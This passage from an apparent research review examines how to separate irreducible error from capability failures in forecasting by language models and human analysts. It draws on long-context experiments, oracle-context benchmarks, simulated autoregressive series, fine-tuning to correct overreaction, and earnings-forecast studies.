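Liu and Liu measured influence rather than accuracy, and there is no answer key for the right probability of selling. The experiment still shows a capability failure. The relevant information is the same at every length, so a judgement that changes with the amount of unrelated text must be wrong at some lengths, although the experiment doesn't show which. When Liu and Liu placed a structured summary of the disclosed facts just before the decision, the influence at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points. That is more than twice the influence in the short filing, so the summary may have made the model overreact.

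Other changes to the prompt or procedure helped less. Longer reasoning did not restore the disclosure's influence, and repeating the disclosure word for word near the decision did little. Having the model summarise the filing in chunks removed the influence even at 2,000 tokens, because the summaries left the disclosure out. A few unsuccessful prompts are therefore weak evidence that an error is irreducible, since they may have been the wrong kind of elicitation.

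A small amount of irrelevant input can also change a decision. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to an investment and then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images made the risky choice 16.8 percentage points more common. The models' stated probabilities that the risky asset was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values, so the error came from how the models chose.

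### Supplying only the relevant passages

Real documents rarely come with filler that an evaluator can add or remove at will. The evaluator can instead give the model only the passages that contain the answer, which is known as *oracle context*. If A_full is the accuracy on the full input and A_oracle the accuracy on the relevant passages alone, the error rate on the full input splits into two parts:

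1 − A_full = (A_oracle − A_full) + (1 − A_oracle).

The difference A_oracle − A_full measures the model's failure to find or use the evidence among the rest of the input. The full input contains the same passages, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with it as with the passages alone.

*Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about chat histories of over 100,000 tokens each. The paper's method retrieves 20 turns of the conversation and links related ones into chains. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

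| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Retrieved turns | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Retrieved turns, linked into chains | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| Relevant passages only | 80.2% | 81.8% |

GPT-4o-mini got 44.2% of the questions wrong when it received the whole conversation. Giving it only the relevant passages removed 24.4 percentage points of that error. The improvement was largest for questions that combine several parts of the conversation, where accuracy rose from 40% to 83%.

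The remaining 19.8 points are harder to interpret because they could come from bad reasoning, from passages that do not settle the answer, or from faulty scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.2% of the questions correctly from the whole conversation, so many of the smaller models' remaining errors were avoidable. On questions about dates and the order of events, it scored 91%, while the smaller models scored about 70% with just the relevant passages.

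This comparison is imperfect because Gemini had the whole conversation, while the relevant passages averaged only about 300 tokens. If the people who selected the passages left out a date, an error could be irreducible for a model that saw only those passages, even if the full conversation would have made it avoidable. Testing Gemini on the same passages would settle this, but *Chain-of-Memory* does not report such a test. Gemini's errors on 10.8% of the questions also do not prove that those questions are unanswerable, since a stronger model might answer them or an audit might find scoring mistakes.

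Xu and colleagues also examined 118 errors, which is how many their method made with Qwen3-32B. They attributed about 30 to retrieval and 88 to reasoning, mostly about time or counting. Qwen3-32B made 91 errors when it received only the relevant passages, so the two ways of counting give similar estimates of how often reasoning fails.

### When the missing evidence concerns the future

In forecasting, extra context can add information that the original input lacked, as live traffic reports would for the delivery van. If the forecast then improves, we can't tell from the improvement whether the model processed the original input badly.

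Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, tested forecasts of 279 numerical series, such as a household's electricity use, with and without text about what was affecting them. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. For sampled forecasts X and X′ and an outcome y, it is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The score is zero for a perfect forecast and equals the absolute error if all the samples are the same. Tang and colleagues divided it by the average size of the outcomes so that they could combine scores from different series.

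MoiraiAgent, a forecasting system that combines a time-series model with a language model, scored 0.357 without text and 0.228 with the original context (lower is better). This improvement mainly reflects the value of the information. When OpenAI's Codex agent had to find the evidence in a collection of 10,342 documents, the score was 0.322. The collection contained the evidence, but Codex recovered only 28% of it, so the difference between 0.322 and 0.228 is mostly due to Codex failing to find and report evidence.

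That information included facts a real forecaster might not have known. For 80 of the series, experts wrote the context after seeing a graph that included the forecast period. One such text gave a price of about $80 a pound for a raw material in late 2001, years after the price history ended. On these 80 tasks, MoiraiAgent's score improved from 0.362 to 0.318 with text about the past only, and to 0.260 with text about the forecast period only. A score with such oracle context is therefore a poor standard for what a model could achieve in advance.

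The other 199 tasks came from existing benchmarks, and many of their series are artificial or edited to fit the text. Without context, MoiraiAgent scored 0.356 on the benchmark tasks and 0.362 on the experts' tasks. The original context lowered the scores to 0.220 and 0.252, so it helped more on the benchmark tasks. The real series may contain more noise, the experts may have left out important causes, or the models may have made poorer use of specialist explanations. The gap of 0.032 could also be chance, since its standard error is about 0.06, judging by the spread of the overall scores. Separating noise from poor use of the text would require knowing the true process behind each series, as evaluators do with simulated data.

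### When the added text changes the best answer

In real documents, added text may be relevant or misleading, so the best answer can change as the input grows. But the lowest achievable error rate, averaged over all cases, cannot rise, because a reader can always ignore the added text.

In the earlier example, 70% of patients with certain symptoms had influenza, and always answering "influenza" gave an error rate of 30%. Suppose the doctor also receives a test result that is correct 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has influenza. Following the test reduces the error rate to 10%. But the 7% of patients who have influenza and test negative now get a wrong answer instead of a right one. An evaluator who selected only those patients would see the error rate rise, even though following the test is the best use of the added information. The guarantee therefore fails when evaluators choose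 cases because the added text is misleading.

*Dr-CiK* deliberately includes misleading documents, but Tang and colleagues checked that a reader could reject every one from the task description or the observed series, so citing one is a capability failure. Some describe a history that contradicts the data, such as a steady rise in a series that has only fluctuated. Codex cited 78% of these.

Even relevant documents can make a model's forecasts worse. On a subset of the tasks, Tang and colleagues gave a small Gemini model all the supporting documents in full, with no misleading ones, and its error was higher than with no text at all. A short statement of the same evidence roughly halved the error.

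Financial researchers have found a similar pattern with information that ought to help. Attila Balogh, Antoine Didisheim, Luciano Somoza and Hanqing Tian tested how well language models forecast earnings from corporate calls and predict market reactions to company news. In both tests, accuracy rose at first as the models received more context and then fell, according to the ESSEC-Amundi Chair's *LLMs Limits in Finance* (2025). The rise can reflect both useful information and better processing. If the forecasting tasks are otherwise the same, the fall is a capability failure, because the models could have ignored the extra context. If long calls come from different companies than short ones, the fall could instead mean that earnings are harder to predict at the companies with long calls.

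Liu and Liu found that the context length at which this overload becomes harmful depends on the model, and that a well-placed summary can restore the influence of a disclosure. The University of Melbourne's *Supporting a more robust use of AI in finance* calls the overload "a fundamental limitation of AI-driven finance", but "fundamental" is too strong given these findings. The harmful length also depends on the prompt, so evaluators need to measure it again when either the model or the prompt changes.

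## Simulated series whose best forecast is known

An evaluator who writes the program that generates a series of numbers knows how much of the series anyone could predict. The program combines a rule with random noise, so the best forecast comes from the rule, and the noise sets the irreducible error. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, uses artificial series for this reason and compares each model's error with the theoretical minimum.

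### A worked example

Many experiments use the first-order autoregressive series

x(t+1) = r x(t) + e(t+1),

where the noise e has mean zero and variance s² and is independent from one step to the next. The number r is the persistence of the series. With r = 0 the series is pure noise, and with r = 1 it is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus noise.

Applying the rule h times gives

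x(t+h) = r^h x(t) + e(t+h) + r e(t+h−1) + … + r^(h−1) e(t+1).

At time t only the first term is known, and the rest averages zero. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is therefore r^h x(t), and its error variance is

s²(1 + r² + … + r^(2(h−1))) = s²(1 − r^(2h)) / (1 − r²).

When r = 0.8 and s² = 1, a forecaster who believes r = 1 always predicts the latest value. The error is then −(1 − r^h) x(t) plus the same unavoidable noise that the best forecast has. Since x(t) has variance s²/(1 − r²), or about 2.78, the mistaken belief adds (1 − r^h)² × 2.78 to the expected squared error.

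| Steps ahead | Irreducible error | Error if the forecaster believes r = 1 | Avoidable part | Slope of signed error on x(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 3.74 | 1.26 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 4.96 | 2.21 | −0.89 |

The forecaster's error rises by 2.62 between one step and five, and 1.48 of that rise is irreducible. Between five steps and ten, most of the rise is avoidable, because the irreducible error levels off while the avoidable error keeps growing.

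When x(t) is 2, the forecaster predicts 2 for five steps ahead, but the outcome averages 0.66. Outcomes fall below the forecast after high values and above it after low ones, so x(t) predicts the signed error even though these errors average zero overall. For the best forecast, the slope in the last column would be zero at every horizon.

The best forecast uses the true r, but a real forecaster has to estimate r from past values, so the standard is slightly unfair. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating r and the mean from 40 past values adds only about 5% to the squared error one step ahead.

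### Interacting series

To explain why forecast errors rise when conditions change, Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, used known processes to generate matched pairs of series that differed in one property. They then split the change in squared error into a change in noise and a change in the forecasts' distance from the best forecast. They checked this method on cases with known answers. When they only increased the noise, the method attributed all but 0.2% of the rise in error to noise. When they only deleted the latest value from a model's input, it attributed the whole rise to distance from the best forecast.

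In one experiment, Lin and colleagues strengthened the influence that four series had on one another. All six forecasting models made larger errors, but only 0.7–3.9% of the increase came from their forecasts moving further from the best possible one. The rest came from the series becoming harder for any model to predict. This is partly a result of the design, because stronger links in these linear systems carry random shocks further. Other kinds of interaction might give a different result. In another test, a series switched more often between regimes, and 14 of 24 forecasting methods made larger errors even though their forecasts moved closer to the best possible one.

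In the deleted-value check, the model was further from the best forecast because it lacked a fact, so that distance does not always indicate a capability failure. Lin and colleagues therefore divide the distance again, into a part due to missing information and a part due to the model. This requires a second reference forecast, the best one possible from the model's own input.

### The error-revision regression

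Outside simulations, researchers often do not know what information a forecaster had, but they may have two successive forecasts of the same outcome. Write F(t) for the forecast of x(t+1) made at time t, and F(t−1) for the forecast of the same value made one step earlier. The error-revision regression is

x(t+1) − F(t) = a + b [F(t) − F(t−1)] + residual.

The left side is the signed error and the bracket is the revision. In the autoregressive series, the best forecaster's revision is r e(t) and the error is e(t+1), which are independent, so b is zero. A negative b means the forecaster overreacted to the news, since outcomes tend to fall below forecasts that have just gone up, and a positive b means the forecaster reacted too little. A forecaster who always predicts the latest value has b = −(1 − r)/2, which is −0.1 when r is 0.8.

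The size of b is a poor measure of how bad the forecasts are. If r = 0, the best forecast is always zero. A forecaster whose successive guesses vary at random then has a b of −0.5, whether the guesses typically miss zero by 1 or by 20. In field data, errors in recording the forecasts can also make b negative.

When the process is known to be autoregressive, regressing the forecasts on x(t) gives a clearer measure. For one-step forecasts, the slope is the *implied persistence*, the value of r that the forecaster seems to use. Random variation in the forecasts makes this slope less precise but does not bias it.

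### People and language models on the same task

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment on which the language-model studies build. The researchers assigned 207 people to series with persistence 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, a mean of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 20. Each person saw 40 past values and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. Their forecasts implied a persistence of 0.45 when the true value was 0, 0.85 when it was 0.6 and 0.99 when it was 1. People thus overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for forecasting. Overreaction was also stronger at longer forecast horizons, as the published version (2023) also reports.

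Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the task to six language models that could read charts. The study used 100 series for each of the same six persistence levels, with five rounds of forecasts on each series. The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true value. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller models, overreacted much as people do.

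The three larger models' five-step forecasts also implied too much persistence, especially for series with low r. The measure exaggerates the excess because it takes the fifth root of the slope. With r = 0.2, the correct five-step slope is 0.0003. A model with a slope of just 0.03 would have an implied persistence of 0.5, but its extra squared error would be negligible.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B overreacted at every persistence level. They supplied the past values as numbers and used the error-revision regression. They then trained the model further on about 30,000 examples from other series, with the best forecast as the target answer. The table compares the model's one-step forecasts with the best ones, whose standard deviation is 20r/√(1 − r²).

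| True persistence | b before training | b after training | Standard deviation of best forecasts | Of the model's, before | Of the model's, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | grows with time | 164 | 157 |

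After training, none of the coefficients differed significantly from zero. The standard deviations are better evidence of the improvement. When r is 0, the next value is independent of anything the model has seen, so any variation in its forecasts adds to the error. Training reduced the expected squared error from about 757 to 416, and the lowest achievable value is 400. Training therefore removed nearly all of the excess error, which was a capability failure.

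Two-step forecasts improved less. When r = 0, the best forecast is always zero, but the trained model's forecasts averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 12. This variation also makes the revisions larger, which pushes b towards zero. The small coefficients after training therefore make the model look closer to optimal than it was.

Prompts helped much less than training. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the coefficients almost unchanged, and warning it against extrapolation reduced them by 4% to 51%. In Bini and colleagues' experiment, telling the larger models that the series was autoregressive made their one-step forecasts more biased. The same description made no difference to MIT students in Afrouzi and colleagues' study.

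### Why the two studies disagree

Bini and colleagues found larger models nearly rational one step ahead, while Gao and colleagues found overreaction throughout. The studies used different models, and Gao and colleagues' Qwen3-32B may resemble the smaller models that also overreacted in Bini and colleagues' experiment. The questions differed too, since Bini and colleagues showed charts and asked for the next values, whereas Gao and colleagues listed numbers and asked for the expected change from the latest value. An answer of "little change" to the second question amounts to a forecast close to the latest value, which is a large mistake when r is low.

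The measures could also disagree about the same forecasts. If a model's forecasts were right on average but erratic, its implied persistence would be correct but b would be negative, because a forecast that is too high by chance produces both an upward revision and a negative error. For the random walk, erratic variation with a standard deviation of about 15 in both forecasts would be enough to produce Qwen3-32B's coefficient of −0.26.

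Erratic forecasts plausibly explain part of Qwen3-32B's result. Its forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves, as they would if it had copied the latest value. But copying is optimal for a random walk and would give b = 0 there, so the model must also have made erratic forecasts or projected recent movements forward. Regressing its forecasts on the last two values would help separate these possibilities. Testing the same model with both prompts and both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

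### Combining two imperfect sources

The best forecast is also known when a model has two noisy estimates of the same quantity. If their errors are independent, with variances v₁ and v₂, the best weighted average weights each estimate in proportion to 1/v. With variances of 1 and 9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined error variance is 0.9. A simple average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first estimate alone.

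*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses this standard in BayesBench, a benchmark of four estimation tasks. Nine models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the distance between the ends of a path and the duration of a conversation. For the first three tasks, models received text, an image or both, so Ma and colleagues could measure the error from each source and calculate how accurate a weighted average of the two would be.

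GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the path task with text alone, but gave the image too much weight when it had both. A text-only score would not show this capability failure. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the weighted average, so the weighted average is only the best of a limited class of methods and does not give the irreducible error.

BayesBench also tests whether models adjust in the right direction when, for example, the experimenters blur an image. An ideal estimator would then rely less on the image and more on its prior expectations. More accurate models generally passed more of these tests, but two of the less accurate ones, Gemma 3 4B and Phi 4 Multimodal, also did fairly well. The tests score only the direction of the adjustment, so a model can pass them and still make large errors.

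### Simulated epidemics and games

In more complicated simulations, no formula gives the best forecast, but the evaluator can replay the same starting point many times with new random numbers. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, did this with a city simulator, a strategy game and an epidemic model. They usually ran 1,000 replays from each starting point. If an event happens in a share q of the replays and a model gives it probability f, the expected squared error is

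q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term is irreducible, and Lee and colleagues score models on the second.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention cut transmission. The models were given 60 days of rising, unlabelled numbers and produced a range of forecasts for up to 210 days ahead. Among 27 models, those with higher general ability, measured across many benchmarks, made worse forecasts (rank correlation −0.62). In a comparison set with linear growth and a similar drop, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61).

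All the models forecast the same series, so differences in noise cannot explain the ranking. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range accordingly. Growth of 10% a day would multiply cases about 490 million times in 210 days, so a few forecasts that extend such growth can dominate an average score. The timing of an intervention could not be predicted from the numbers, but the models could have avoided assigning substantial probability to 210 days of uninterrupted growth.

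The result also depends on the scoring method. On questions from the strategy game, more capable models did worse when the score covered the whole range of possible outcomes (a correlation of −0.51), but better when Merrill and colleagues used the same forecasts only to judge whether the outcome would exceed a fixed threshold (+0.50). The threshold score gives no extra penalty for a forecast that is a million times too high.

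In the later benchmark, more capable models forecast epidemics better, with correlations of 0.75 without vaccination and 0.67 with it. That task was easier to interpret because the models knew they were forecasting an epidemic among 5,000 people, received the disease's parameters, and had to forecast only 20 or 40 days ahead. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a calculation that applied standard epidemic equations to the numbers in the report. The calculation used no other facts about the epidemic, so the other 17 models made avoidable errors.

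The strategy game's results also differed. The earlier study found a negative correlation at the longest horizon, while Lee and colleagues found a positive one at every horizon. The questions and the scoring both changed between the studies, and neither study shows which change mattered.

For the game, the score above the irreducible error still combines limited ability with missing information, because the replays start from the complete saved game but the models read only a summary of about 4,900 tokens. For events with a probability between 5% and 95%, no model beat a baseline that used the frequency of similar events in other games, which the models had not seen. For rarer events, 9 of the 24 models beat it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), an earlier paper on the benchmark, describes separate questions that check whether a model has understood the summary. These can identify misreadings but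 not how much the summary leaves out.

### Do the results carry over to real tasks?

Real series are seldom pure noise, so a forecaster may reasonably expect some persistence in an artificial one, but seeing forty past values should largely correct that expectation. Afrouzi and colleagues found that a simple statistical procedure fitted to the past values came close to the best forecast. Errors on these series are therefore genuine failures, though a forecaster who makes them might do better on series that resemble familiar ones.

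Some failures recur in real data. In the strategy game, at the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models scored worse on measles at long horizons, but found no such pattern for influenza, whose outbreaks were less explosive.

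Both measles findings can be true because the models' upper forecasts were usually too low but occasionally far too high. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentile. Abler models came closer to the correct 90%, but their overshoots were so large that their average score was worse.

Scores on the simulated worlds also correlate with scores on two of three benchmarks of real forecasting, at 0.90 and 0.86. Much of this correlation may reflect general ability. The correlations that remained after adjusting for it were positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

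The best forecast of real stock returns is unknown, so a model's bias can only be estimated. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for large American companies, without names or dates. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, the model raised its forecast for the next month by 0.39 points, whereas the actual next-month return was slightly lower. The direction of the bias is clear, but its exact size is not, because past returns explained only 0.7% of the variation in the next month's returns. After training on earlier real returns, the model lowered its forecast by 0.12 points for each extra point. Actual returns in the test period were lower by 0.05 points for each extra point, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the training may have overcorrected.

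## Company earnings: signed and absolute forecast errors

An evaluator can calculate the best possible forecast for a simulated series but not for a real company's profits, because nobody knows the process that generates them. Analysts at banks and brokerages publish forecasts of earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, and researchers now ask language models for the same forecasts. Analysts and models both make larger errors for some companies than for others.

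Suppose a young drug company has an even chance of earning $3 a share if a regulator approves its only product or losing $1 a share if not. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is $1, which misses by $2 either way. At an electricity supplier with regulated prices, the best forecast might miss by ten cents. Even a forecaster who made perfect use of all available information would have an absolute error 20 times as large for the drug company. Larger absolute errors at complex companies may therefore reflect less predictable earnings, worse forecasting because the companies are harder to analyse, or both.

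### Testing the sign of the error

The irreducible part of a forecast's signed error averages zero given everything the forecaster knew, so no fact available at the time can predict it. An evaluator can pick such a fact S and a measure of complexity C, and fit the regression

signed error = a + bS + cC + d(S × C) + residual.

For a company of complexity C, the slope of the error on S is b + dC. If the forecaster uses S correctly, the slope is zero at every level of complexity. If the slope moves away from zero as C rises, the forecaster uses S less well for more complex companies. Noisier profits make the slope harder to estimate but do not shift the estimate on average.

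For example, a build-up of unsold goods often precedes lower profits. Suppose a build-up of typical size lowers next year's earnings by 20 cents a share at every company. A forecaster subtracts the full 20 cents at companies with one business, but only 5 cents at companies with ten divisions, where the inventory figure is harder to find. The slope is then zero at the simple companies and −15 cents at the complex ones. If unpredictable events move earnings by about a dollar a share, this mistake raises the typical absolute error by only 1%. But with a thousand complex companies and independent errors, the standard error of the slope is about 3 cents, so the signed test would easily detect it.

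The test works only if S was in the forecaster's input. Evaluators also have to make errors comparable across companies, because the same percentage error amounts to more cents at a company with higher earnings per share. Most studies divide errors by the share price, which can exaggerate them at companies whose price has collapsed.

### Analysts against a statistical forecast

Instead of testing one fact at a time, researchers can combine many facts into a statistical forecast and use it as the reference. van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, did this for American companies from 1986 to 2019. Their reference was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups by facts such as last year's earnings and predicts the average outcome for the group. The inputs were past earnings, share prices and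 returns, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy and the analysts' own forecasts. For each company and month, they estimated

bias = (analysts' forecast − random forest's forecast) / share price.

This estimate is available before the company reports its earnings. The table gives average errors in dollars per share, calculated as outcome minus forecast, so a negative number means the forecasts were too high.

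| Horizon | Analysts' mean signed error | Random forest's mean signed error | Analysts' mean squared error | Random forest's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −0.028 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | −0.053 | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | −0.072 | −0.002 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | −0.154 | −0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | −0.384 | 0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

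Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so at longer ones. Part of the jump between three quarters and one year arises because the last two rows cover annual earnings, which are larger. As a share of actual earnings, the excess rose from 10% at one quarter to 21% at three quarters for quarterly earnings, and from 13% at one year to 28% at two years for annual earnings.

The analysts' squared error rose by 1.32 from one-year to two-year forecasts, and the random forest's rose by nearly as much, 1.23. Much of that rise may be irreducible, but the random forest can't show exactly how much, because it probably left some information unused. Subtracting 38 cents from every two-year analyst forecast would have cut the analysts' squared error to about 1.86, below the random forest's, although nobody knew the right amount to subtract in advance.

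Share prices provide a separate check on the estimated bias. Shares in the fifth of companies with the most optimistic forecasts, relative to the random forest, returned −0.14% a month on average, while shares in the fifth with the least optimistic forecasts returned 1.32%. This gap would be surprising if the estimated bias were only error in the random forest.

The bias was larger at small companies (correlation with size −0.22) and at those with volatile share prices (0.24). Earnings at both kinds of company are also likely to be hard to predict. Neither size nor volatility directly measures complexity, though, and van Binsbergen and colleagues did not test whether analysts misuse particular facts more at complex companies.

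### Information, bias and noise

Analysts also know things that a statistical forecast does not, for example from talking to a company's managers. de Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, therefore split the difference between the analysts' mean squared error and that of a forecast from public data into three parts:

analysts' error − statistical error = bias + noise − information advantage.

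"Noise" here means erratic variation in the forecasts, which is a failing of the forecaster, unlike the irreducible noise in the outcome. Bias is the average squared distance between how analysts use the public data and the best use of it. The information advantage is the variance of the part of earnings that analysts can predict from what they know beyond the public data.

To estimate the parts, de Silva and Thesmar predicted both actual earnings and the analysts' forecasts from the same public data. The average squared difference between the two predictions measures the bias. Each prediction also leaves an unexplained remainder. If the remainders of earnings and forecasts are positively correlated, analysts must know something that isn't in the data, so the covariance of the remainders measures the information advantage. The rest of the variance in the forecasts' remainder is noise.

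The sample covered non-financial American companies from 1990 to 2020, with about 48,000 company-years at the one-year horizon, 40,000 at two years and 11,000 at three. The first three rows of the table give squared errors as a percentage of average squared earnings per share. The other rows are averages across seven statistical methods, with earnings divided by share price, so the rows do not add up exactly.

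| | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' squared error | 11.0% | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| Random forest, public data only | 15.6% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Random forest, public data and analysts' forecasts | 10.0% | 24.2% | 24.3% |
| Information advantage | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Bias | 2.4% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Noise | 1.6% | 5.2% | 8.7% |

Analysts beat the random forest one year ahead because their extra information outweighed their bias and noise. At longer horizons, their information advantage stayed about the same, while their bias and noise increased several-fold. Much of their error at two and three years therefore came from limited ability. Three-year forecasts exist mainly for large, old and profitable companies, but de Silva and Thesmar found the same pattern among companies with forecasts at all three horizons.

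The split between information advantage and noise assumes that analysts use their private information without bias. Suppose that the correct response to this information would adjust forecasts with a variance of 4, but analysts react 1.5 times as strongly as they should and make no other mistakes. The method then gives an information advantage of 6 and noise of 3. The difference of 3 is the correct net advantage over the statistical forecast, but what is counted as noise is a consistent overreaction. De Silva and Thesmar used stronger assumptions to allow for such overreaction and found some at long horizons. Noise still grew with the horizon, but less steeply.

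They also found more noise in forecasts for companies with more volatile earnings. Irreducible error and error from limited ability are both higher at those companies, so neither can be measured from the total error alone.

### The reference forecast has biases too

Frank, Gao and Yang object in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) that good statistical forecasts can fail the usual tests of bias. Forecasting programs use *regularization*, which makes a model respond less strongly to its data so that it does not fit chance patterns in the training sample. This introduces some bias but can reduce the total error.

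The error-revision regression covered 99,963 company-years from 1986 to 2019. A positive coefficient suggests underreaction, and a negative one suggests overreaction. For forecasts one year ahead, the coefficient was 0.114 for analysts and 0.044 for a random forest. For forecasts two years ahead, it was about zero for analysts and −0.237 for the random forest. Because the random forest has no emotions or cognitive habits, failing this test does not prove that a forecaster's errors come from human psychology.

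Frank and colleagues then varied the regularization in gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The learning rate sets how much each tree can correct, so a lower rate means stronger regularization.

| Learning rate | Error-revision coefficient | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.675 | 2.242 |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.962 |
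| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.907 |
| 0.3 | −0.012 | 0.923 |
| 0.4 | −0.040 | 0.946 |

The most accurate setting had a coefficient clearly different from zero. At a rate of 0.3, the forecasts passed the test but were less accurate.

Their theory describes a forecaster who sees a noisy signal of a company's true earning power. Let the earning power have variance V and persistence r, let the noise in the signal have variance N and no persistence, and let λ be the strength of the regularization. The coefficient is then

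[(1 − r²)λ − r²N] / [(1 − r²)V + (1 + r²)N].

Regularization raises the coefficient and noise lowers it. With r = 0.8, V = 1 and λ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 if the signal contains no noise and −0.12 if N is 0.5. The forecaster gives the signal too little weight in both cases, but the negative coefficient looks like overreaction. If λ is about 0.9, the two effects cancel and the forecaster passes the test, even though its errors are larger than they would be without regularization.

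The theory assumes a forecaster who uses only the latest signal. An ideal forecaster, who knew the process and combined all past signals, would have a coefficient of zero. The negative term therefore comes from discarding older signals, which is a capability failure if they are in the input. Regularization is easier to justify, because real forecasters must estimate how earnings behave from limited data.

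The objection still matters for studies that use a random forest as the reference. In the data of Frank and colleagues, analysts' one-year forecasts were 21 cents too high on average, and the random forest's were 10 cents too high. Analysts would seem only 11 cents too optimistic if measured against the random forest. (Frank and colleagues call these forecasts "overly pessimistic", but outcomes fell below the forecasts, which means they were too optimistic.) For two-year forecasts, the random forest was also slightly less accurate than the analysts, even though it used their forecasts as an input.

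Comparing companies by research spending comes close to testing the effect of complexity. The coefficient was lower at companies with above-average research spending than at the others, both for analysts (0.103 versus 0.125) and for gradient boosting (0.034 versus 0.092). Noisier signals from research-heavy companies would produce the same difference. An evaluator who found this pattern in a language model could not conclude that the model reasons badly about complex companies.

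Frank and colleagues also argue that analysts themselves adopted regularized methods after 2013, when free software made them easy to use. The coefficient fell by 0.167 among analysts with technical degrees and by 0.121 among the others. This is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.046 has a standard error of about 0.1 if the estimates are independent.

A stricter reference forecast can partly answer the objection. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) describes a model by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues that can depart from survey forecasts only where doing so improved accuracy in a test on the preceding data. From 2005 to 2023, its forecasts of corporate earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. This is strong evidence that analysts left information unused, although some of the model's own error may also be avoidable.

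### GPT as an earnings analyst

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can do an analyst's work. The October 2025 version covers 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen American companies. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, received the text of each release and ten financial statements. It picked the three most informative sentences and three key financial measures, then forecast earnings per share a year ahead.

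The main result is that the model's error was lower when it agreed more with analysts about which measures matter. The researchers measured agreement by counting how many of the model's three measures were also among the three that analysts most often forecast for the company. When agreement was one standard deviation higher, the model's error was 16.8% lower, or 5.6% lower after controlling for the company's size, the number of analysts following it and the style of the press release.

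These are all absolute errors divided by the share price. The link might mean that the model forecasts better when it focuses on the right measures. But companies where the right measures are obvious may also have more predictable earnings, in which case the model's errors would be smaller there even if its choice of measures made no difference.

To control for this problem, Li and colleagues subtracted the analysts' absolute error from the model's and found that the remaining gap also shrank as agreement increased. Subtraction removes the effect of difficulty only if difficulty adds the same amount to both errors. If it multiplies them, the gap grows for companies that are harder to forecast, even when the model's skill relative to the analysts' is constant. The analysts' errors in this table are the model's errors minus the reported gaps.

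| Measures shared with analysts | Releases | GPT-4 Turbo's error, % of share price | Analysts' error, % of share price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1,881 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2,785 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2,166 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

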